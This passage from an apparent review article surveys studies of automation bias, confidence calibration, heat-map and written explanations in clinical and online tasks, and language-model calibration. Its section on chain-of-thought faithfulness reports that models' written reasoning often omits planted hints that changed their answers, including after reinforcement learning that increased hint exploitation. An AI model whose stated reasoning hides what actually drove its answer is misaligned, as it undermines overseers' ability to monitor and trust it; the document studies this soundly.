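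In the Michigan trial, each clinician saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. They might have missed it even with more cases. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians feedback on a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The feedback showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

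### Withholding wrong predictions

If clinicians cannot recognise a bad prediction from a heat map, a system could hide the prediction instead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses. The clinicians first assessed three patients alone. For the next six, one group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld all the wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

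The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system was much better at finding errors than a real one would be. But they added some mistakes, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions for the conditions whose predictions the system would withhold.

| Setting | Accuracy | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
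|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The middle column is the share of patients without the condition who received treatment, and the last column is the share with the condition who did not. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but missed treatment remained significantly higher than when clinicians worked alone. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed in advance that it did not mean this.

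Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance.

This suggests that even if a heat map convinced clinicians to ignore a wrong score, they might still make worse decisions than they would have without the model.

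### Written explanations and heat maps

The Michigan heat maps highlighted irrelevant features when the model was wrong. But real explanations can look sensible when the advice is wrong and strange when the advice is right. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied these combinations with 85 doctors and medical students, who each examined 80 chest X-rays.

For each X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of suggestions were right. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists rated how medically accurate each explanation was, rather than how faithful it was to the model.

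Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. If the written explanation was relatively accurate, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than they were without an explanation.

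Explanations helped most when good ones accompanied correct suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions. In those cases, participants were 4.5 points more accurate with both heat maps and text than with heat maps alone, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. When the explanation and the suggestion differed in quality, heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. A doctor cannot tell in advance which situation applies without knowing whether the suggestion is correct.

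Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They liked written explanations best and heat maps least. They also thought the model was less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

These results are somewhat more favourable to heat maps than those of the Michigan trial, possibly because Kayser and colleagues asked participants to rate how useful each explanation was for judging the suggestion, partly to make them engage with it, and doubled the pay of the most accurate 20%. Clinicians on a busy ward may look less closely at the explanations.

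### Step-by-step reasoning and citations

Large language models can give more detailed reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working without help.

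The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their other results give limited support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief output. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% versus 75%). The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the advice, but they found no significant benefit among patients for whom the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

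Clinicians can check the sources a system cites. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians used a system that answered medical questions and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They first answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

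| Physician's first answer | System's answer | Physician's final answer | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

On questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% when they did not. It was therefore reasonable to trust answers more when they appeared supported, but physicians were also much less likely to resist wrong answers that appeared supported.

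The experiment does not show how much of this the citations caused, because no physicians saw answers without them. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been more likely to judge that its sources supported it.

### What reviews of clinical studies found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with a total of 861 clinicians. The median study had only ten participants, and they rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The table counts the studies that explicitly measured each outcome.

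| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results for diagnostic decisions look encouraging, but some studies compared a model and its explanations with no model at all. In one study that the reviewers cite as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The predictions produced nearly all of the improvement, and adding heat maps made no significant difference.

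Explanations appear less helpful when compared with the same kind of help without them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment where radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with explanatory heat maps than with the model alone. The article argues that explanations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even if they cannot reliably detect spurious correlations.

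Few studies tested what happens when the model is wrong. In one that Ud Din and colleagues describe, clinicians followed 86% of deliberately wrong predictions despite the explanations. In another, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. Both studies with positive safety results used designs intended to prevent uncritical agreement. One added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as opposing sides do in court.

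## Lay decision-makers with overconfident scores and unfamiliar cases

Clinicians have little time for experiments, so much of the research on how people use confidence scores relies on members of the public doing short tasks online. In these tasks, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as how far the score exceeds the model's accuracy.

### Scores and attributions on an income task

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to judge whether someone in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants first answered alone, then saw information from a model and chose between their own answer and the model's. Some saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. On the 40 cases,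 which were spread evenly over the model's confidence levels, people alone were right 65% of the time and the model was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, which had 72 participants, those who saw the model's confidence score used it sensibly, choosing the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see the score chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. The score had the same effect when people had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer.

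But the score did not make their final answers more accurate. When the score was high, people usually agreed with the model already, so there were few errors to correct. When the score was low, people found the case hard too, and their own answers were no better than the model's. The model was more accurate than people on average at every confidence level, so knowing when to distrust it helped little.

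In a second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a score. Orange bars showed which facts raised the predicted chance of a high income, and blue bars showed which facts lowered it. These participants chose the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, as did people who saw neither a score nor an explanation. The chart contained much of the same information as the score, since orange and blue bars that nearly cancel out indicate low confidence, but participants apparently did not extract it.

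But only nine people saw the chart. A comparison of two groups that small would usually miss a difference in accuracy smaller than about 9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also showed the score and the chart to different people, so they did not test whether an explanation adds anything to a score.

### A score that is ten points too high

If people follow a model more when its confidence is high, an overconfident score should lead them to accept more wrong answers. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 252 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The "model" was a script that was right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%.

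Participants practised on ten photographs and then classified 30 more. In the first experiment, they received no feedback. In the second, they read a statement during practice that the model was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and learned after each photograph whether their answer was right. The table shows what they did on the final 30 photographs. The last column gives the improvement over their first answers, in percentage points.

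| Average confidence | Statement and feedback | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

The values in the fourth column are high in every group, probably because they include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

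Without the statement and feedback, the overconfident score led people to accept more wrong advice but no more right advice, and they gained less from the model. Only 26% of them recognised that the model was overconfident, which is not surprising because they never learned which answers were right. Even with feedback, ten photographs would have been too few to show this. The model got seven right during practice, but a model that was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in about a third of such samples.

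In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people have no feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. A model that shares its users' mistakes could therefore seem more reliable than it is.

Of the participants given the statement and feedback, 74% recognised the overconfidence, although the statement had told them about it directly. They accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their gain in accuracy did not change significantly. Their average trust in the model's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. They seem to have concluded that a model with unreliable confidence scores also gives unreliable answers.

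Correcting the overconfident score helped participants more than warning them about it. Those given a calibrated score and no other help gained 11.9 points, compared with 8.0 for those told that their model was overconfident. After a distribution shift, though, an engineer without new labels may suspect that the scores are too high but not know by how much, so a warning may be the only option.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) reports that exaggerating a model's confidence improved people's final answers in four tasks. This can happen when people ignore too much good advice, because they are more likely to take advice that comes with a higher confidence score. As with the random heat maps on hotel reviews, the benefit might disappear if a distribution shift made the model less accurate.

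A high confidence score can also lead people to make less effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave too little weight to a model's predictions overall, but made less effort when the model was confident. If the same happened after a distribution shift, people would make the least effort on the model's confident errors, which they most need to catch.

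### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

The photograph experiment changed the score but not the data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, did the reverse, testing people on cases unlike the model's training data without showing any confidence scores. They used three tasks:

- predicting whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, with a model trained on defendants aged 25 or over and tested on younger ones as well
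- predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with a model trained on those aged 26 or over
- identifying a person's occupation from an online biography, with a model trained on biographies of at least 281 characters

The researchers chose these cut-offs and the sample of test cases to maximize the model's loss of accuracy, so the size of the drop is not typical. The table shows how often people and the model were right when each worked alone.

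| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Occupation | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first two tasks, so neither people nor the model could predict much about young defendants.

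For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 1,296 people to six conditions. Most participants practised on five or six examples with explanations. Everyone then judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. "Static" help showed the model's answer and highlighted the important features or words. "Interactive" help also let people change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed.

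On familiar cases, the model alone was significantly more accurate than people in every condition. The next table shows whether the model alone or people with the help described were more accurate on the unfamiliar cases.

| Help in practice | Help in the test | Pretrial release | Reoffending | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | People | Model | Model |
| Static | None | Model | Model | Model |
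| Static | Static | People | Model | Model |
| Interactive | None | People | People | Model |
| Interactive | Static | People | Model | Model |
| Interactive | Interactive | Model | Model | Model |

The model was significantly more accurate than people in every condition of the occupation task. Where people were more accurate than the model, the difference was never significant. People came closer to the model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks. In the two tasks about defendants, this was because the model's accuracy fell further than theirs.

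In the pretrial task, people were less likely to give the same wrong answer as the model when the defendant was young, probably because their own judgements differed more from the model's for young defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may also be better at detecting the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but people who never saw the model's answers showed the same pattern, and they can't have been detecting its mistakes.

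In the occupation task, people who saw static help throughout agreed with the model more often on short biographies, even though the model was less accurate on those. This may be because short biographies contain little information and people rely on the model when they are unsure.

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), participants relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues report that the participants knew about the shift, so knowing that the data have changed may not be enough to make people more cautious.

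### Why interactive explanations seemed useful

In the two tasks about defendants, among people who had help during the test, those with interactive explanations were more likely than those with static ones to call the help useful. But they were no more accurate, and no better at rejecting wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations made an unfamiliar task feel easier. In the occupation task, where people already had a good idea of what to look for, people did not find interactive explanations significantly more useful than static ones.

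The features people considered important may help explain why they did not become more accurate. In the pretrial task, the best predictors were previous arrests, convictions and failures to appear in court. People who had used interactive explanations were less likely to list previous convictions among the features that most influenced them, and more likely to list age and type of offence. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to list race and sex. Being able to change any detail may have drawn their attention to features they already considered important.

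The model treated a violent offence as evidence that a defendant would comply with the terms of release, but one participant in the pilot interviews thought it should count as evidence against compliance. The researchers suggest a plausible explanation, that people facing serious consequences may be more careful. A user who rejects every surprising feature will therefore reject some valid ones along with the spurious ones.

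These results do not rule out a small benefit. With 216 people per condition and ten unfamiliar cases per person, comparing two conditions would reliably detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more. Liu and colleagues also had no condition that showed the model's answer without highlights. Their occupation results show that seeing both improved accuracy, but not whether the highlights contributed.

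The highlights also omitted the most relevant information, which was that the model's training data included nobody as young as the defendant. They showed only how the defendant's age affected the prediction.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

A direct warning can supply this information. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust an algorithm's predictions. Some cases resembled the algorithm's training data, and others were outliers that called for larger adjustments. People who saw both types adjusted them too similarly. Their adjusted predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of people who saw only one type.

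For example, suppose the best adjustment is 2 for a familiar case and 10 for an outlier. Someone who adjusts both by 6 is off by 4 each time. A warning on the outlier might lead them to adjust the familiar case by 4 and the outlier by 8, which would halve both errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested warnings on cases with outlying feature values, "endorsements" on cases with typical values, and the two together. Warnings reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the combination by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages also helped with values just outside the training range.

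These results are better than those from most tests of explanations. A warning is also easier to use, because the user is told that the case is unusual and doesn't have to work out whether a feature highlighted on a heat map is a reason for doubt. The user still has to know how to adjust the prediction. The results don't include a comparison of warnings with explanations, so it is unclear which would help more on the same task.

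A warning based on unusual feature values would also miss some errors that an explanation might reveal. For example, it would not flag a waterbird on land that a model calls a landbird, because neither the bird nor the background is unusual by itself.

A system can also present the same information as a score. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study in which potential users saw a "confidence score" based on whether the input resembled the training data. When the score was low, they trusted the prediction less and were less willing to base a medical decision on it. This response is sensible, but the study did not measure whether people's decisions were right.

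In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people either a medical AI system's accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error was more effective at limiting the influence of the system's biased recommendations. But this kind of warning describes the system as a whole, so people cannot use it to tell which recommendations to reject.

### Practice at finding the model's mistakes

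Training is another way to make people more critical of a model. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model that judged 80% of them correctly. LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced each prediction. Participants judged two sets of ten reviews, and between the sets most of them "debugged" the model on eight other reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong, said whether the model's answer was right, and then received feedback. A control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

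After debugging, people switched to the model's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They became less likely to switch when the model was right and they were wrong, but no more likely to keep their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong. These changes did not differ significantly between the debugging and control groups, so debugging may not have caused them.

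If debugging did make people more sceptical, the choice of examples may be part of the reason. The model was wrong about four of the eight practice reviews but only two of every ten in the main task, so people who learned from the feedback would have underestimated its accuracy. Most already did before debugging, when participants thought the model was right about six times out of ten.

Participants also learned from the feedback what a sensible explanation looks like, rather than what the model had used. The researchers used written guidelines for detecting fake reviews to decide which highlights were "correct". If the model had relied on the word "hotel", participants learned to mark it as neutral, but they could not tell from this whether the prediction was wrong.

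All the reviews came from one dataset, and the model was more accurate than its users throughout. Greater scepticism could be useful if a shift made the model less accurate than its users, so a fair test would have to include such a shift.

### An experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments compared people's decisions with and without an explanation when a real shift had made the model's score overconfident. Li and colleagues used an overconfident score but no shift or explanations, and Liu and colleagues used a real shift but no scores. The Michigan trial with clinicians came closest because it compared scores with and without heat maps, but the researchers had built the bias into the model themselves.

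Two studies from 2026 address related questions. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues examines when to automate a decision and when to show people a prediction. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a formula that combines a person's forecast $\phi_H$ with a model's forecast $\phi_{AI}$:

$$\hat{\theta} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \phi_H + \beta_2 \phi_{AI}.$$

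The researchers chose the formula's weights using forecasts on some topics, then applied them to a topic they had left out. On some new topics, the formula did at least as well as one fitted to that topic, but the relation between human and model forecasts changed in ways that were hard to predict. Even a user who had learned exactly how much to rely on a model may therefore need to rely on it more or less after a shift.

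The missing experiment would need at least four groups judging the same shifted cases. One group would see the original score, another would see a recalibrated score, and the other two would each see one of these scores with explanations. A fifth group, given the recalibrated score and an outlier warning, would show whether explanations do better than a simpler message. With groups as large as those of Liu and colleagues, the experiment could detect a benefit of about 4 percentage points. Detecting a benefit of 2 points would take about four times as many people.

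## Language models: stated confidence and written reasons on unfamiliar tasks

Many people now take advice from language models. These models write their answers as text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so their confidence scores and explanations take different forms from those of the classifiers discussed so far.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. One common confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_t$ of the $n$ tokens in its response:

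$$\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% give a score of 71%, their geometric mean. The alternative is stated confidence, where the user asks the model to write how likely its answer is to be right.

Token probabilities can be a misleading measure of confidence when a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to come next, whether or not C is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared the two kinds of score.

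### Overconfidence on hard questions

In a study with a preregistered analysis plan, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them.

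The researchers gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at which the person died and state the probability that its guess was within a given number of years. Changing that number varied the difficulty without changing the subject. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability, from official life tables, was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

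This happens when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, as with image classifiers on blurred photographs. A shift to unfamiliar questions could have the same effect if those questions were harder. But the study varied difficulty rather than familiarity, so it does not directly measure the effect of a shift.

The average also hides a large difference between chat and reasoning models. On the life-expectancy questions, the six chat models stated 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. The five reasoning models, which are designed to work through a problem at length, stated 53.5% and scored 54.2%. A ten-point increase in difficulty raised overconfidence by about 7 points in the chat models but by less than 2 in the reasoning models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

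### Calibration learned from maths problems

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns to state its confidence on maths problems also states it accurately on other subjects. Their models state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. During training, a model attempts each problem several times, and the target for the first confidence is the share of attempts that were right. The target for the second is 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if wrong.

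Stating confidence $p$ when the target is $t$ earns a reward of $1 - (p - t)^2$. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward for the second confidence is

$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2,$$

which is highest when $p = q$. The model also earns a reward for right answers, because otherwise it could do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

The table shows results for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, before and after this training, based on the confidence they stated after answering.

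| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Maths | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| 7 billion | Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 7 billion | Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7 billion | Difficult facts (SimpleQA) | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30 billion | Maths | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
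| 30 billion | Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 30 billion | Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| 30 billion | Difficult facts (SimpleQA) | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

Calibration improved on every new subject, but discrimination did not always improve. On graduate science, the smaller model's ECE fell by more than three quarters while its AUROC stayed the same. Its confidence became lower and more realistic overall, but a user could not use it to pick out wrong answers any better than before.

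The models got only 5% of the difficult facts right. The smaller model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.296, so if it was overconfident at every level, its stated confidence averaged about 35%.

Training that rewarded only right answers made calibration worse. On graduate-level science questions, it raised the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.609. Since the model was right 38.6% of the time, it must have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer.

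Outside maths, working through the question raised the smaller model's confidence by an average of 5.0 points between the two scores when its answer was right, and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when its answer was wrong. The reasoning therefore made the model's confidence a slightly better guide to whether its answer was right.

The effect of training can also depend on whether the score is taken before or after the model reasons. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on maths made a token-based score taken before any reasoning worse than chance at predicting which problems a model would solve. Scores taken from the same model after reasoning were useful for choosing among its answers.

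### Calibration without labels

Finlay and colleagues needed to know the right answers to their training problems. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use a method that needs only questions:

1. Ask the model each question twice, and record whether the two answers match.
2. Find how often answers match at each level of an existing confidence score, using a curve that never goes down as the score rises.
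3. For a new question, generate one answer and report the matching rate for its score.

For example, if the second answer matches the first on 70 of 100 questions with confidence scores near 90%, the new confidence for those questions is 70%. One version starts from token probabilities. Another first trains a small model to predict matches from the language model's internal features.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models. When the test questions came from the same source as the calibration questions, the two versions lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 and 0.083. The next table gives the ECE for questions from different languages or datasets.

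| Score | Other languages | Other maths problems | Other factual questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.175 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 | 0.236 |
| Matching, from token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Matching, from internal features | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 | 0.110 |
| Agreement with 100 new answers to each question | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.074 |

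The version that did best on familiar questions was less reliable after a shift, and on other maths problems it was worse than no correction. The version that used internal features remained more reliable. Generating 100 more answers to every new question worked best, but it takes far more computation.

All of these agreement scores share a weakness. Let $C$ be the reported confidence, $S$ the probability that a second answer would match, and $Z$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Then

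$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\big| \;\leq\; \big|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\big|.$$

The method reduces the first term on the right. The second term is large when a model repeats the same mistake, as the networks in an image ensemble do when they all rely on the same background.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of confidence score on 11 language models and found that the scores often barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed. In a simulation, a score that reflected only the difficulty of the question had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would give two contradictory answers to the same question equal confidence, so it couldn't help a user choose between them, though it could show which questions to check.

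### Planting a cue and reading the reasons

A model's written reasoning might reveal a misleading cue that its confidence score misses. Many models write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that leads up to the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether this reasoning mentions irrelevant influences. In one version, they showed a model worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first, then asked a new question. The position of the answer was a spurious feature. If the pattern led the model to choose a wrong first option, the researchers could check whether its reasoning mentioned the pattern.

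According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), such cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a variation in which a black square marks the right answer in each example but a wrong answer in the new question.

Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions, such as a suggested answer or a tag that appeared to contain the answer key. They asked each question with and without the hint and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

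Young applied this design to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives two estimates of how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. For the first, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the second, any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", counted as acknowledging the hint, and three other models judged the rest.

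| Hint | Changed answers | Single judge | Phrases, then judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag containing the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

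The result depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the single judge found that it relied on the professor's opinion only about half the time. Some answers may also have changed by chance, which would matter most for the hint about a supposed earlier answer, because only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with that hint.

The single judge's estimates of the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed since the earlier test.

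A user who reads only the final answer is much less likely to see the model acknowledge the hint. In a second analysis in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords suggesting that the model had acknowledged the hint. Among cases where a model chose the hinted answer, the keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4%, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B's final answers never contained them. These figures are approximate, because a keyword such as "consistent" can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint.

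Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025. The models' reasoning mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials. Excluding one model with few trials, the rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are not comparable with Young's because they include trials in which the hint did not affect the answer, so the model may have had no reason to mention it.

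Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100%. But they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. If one question in ten contained a hint, only 14% of their reports of hints would be correct.

### When the reasoning omits the cue

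Reasoning that does not mention a cue is only weak evidence that the cue had no effect. Suppose a cue determines 20% of a model's answers, and the reasoning mentions the cue only in those cases. If the cue is mentioned in 70% of them, an answer without a mention still has a 7% chance of depending on the cue. If it is mentioned in only 25%, the chance is 16%, barely lower than the original 20%. The reasoning may also contain a plausible argument for the wrong answer, which could make the user more confident in that answer.

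Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Text cannot describe everything that happens inside a model, and the steps it does describe may still affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava replaced reasoning that omitted an influential hint with three dots. In many of their tests on small models, this changed more than 20% of the answers, which means the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

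They also generated many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a tag or a black square, generating more responses made little difference. An auditor could look for some hidden influences by generating repeated responses. If each response independently has a 13% chance of mentioning a hint, at least one of 16 will mention it about 89% of the time, but an ordinary user who reads one response will usually not see it mentioned.

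As with the hospital tags on X-rays, an engineer who already suspects a cue can test it directly, in this case by removing it and asking the model again. Researchers planted the cues in all these experiments, so the results do not show whether written reasons would help an engineer find a cue they did not already suspect. The experiments also did not test whether a confidence score would have revealed the same errors.

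### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A written explanation might help a reader judge whether a model's answer is right, even if it does not show how the model reached that answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions after seeing a response to each from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation and links to sources, and measured how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

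| Response | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
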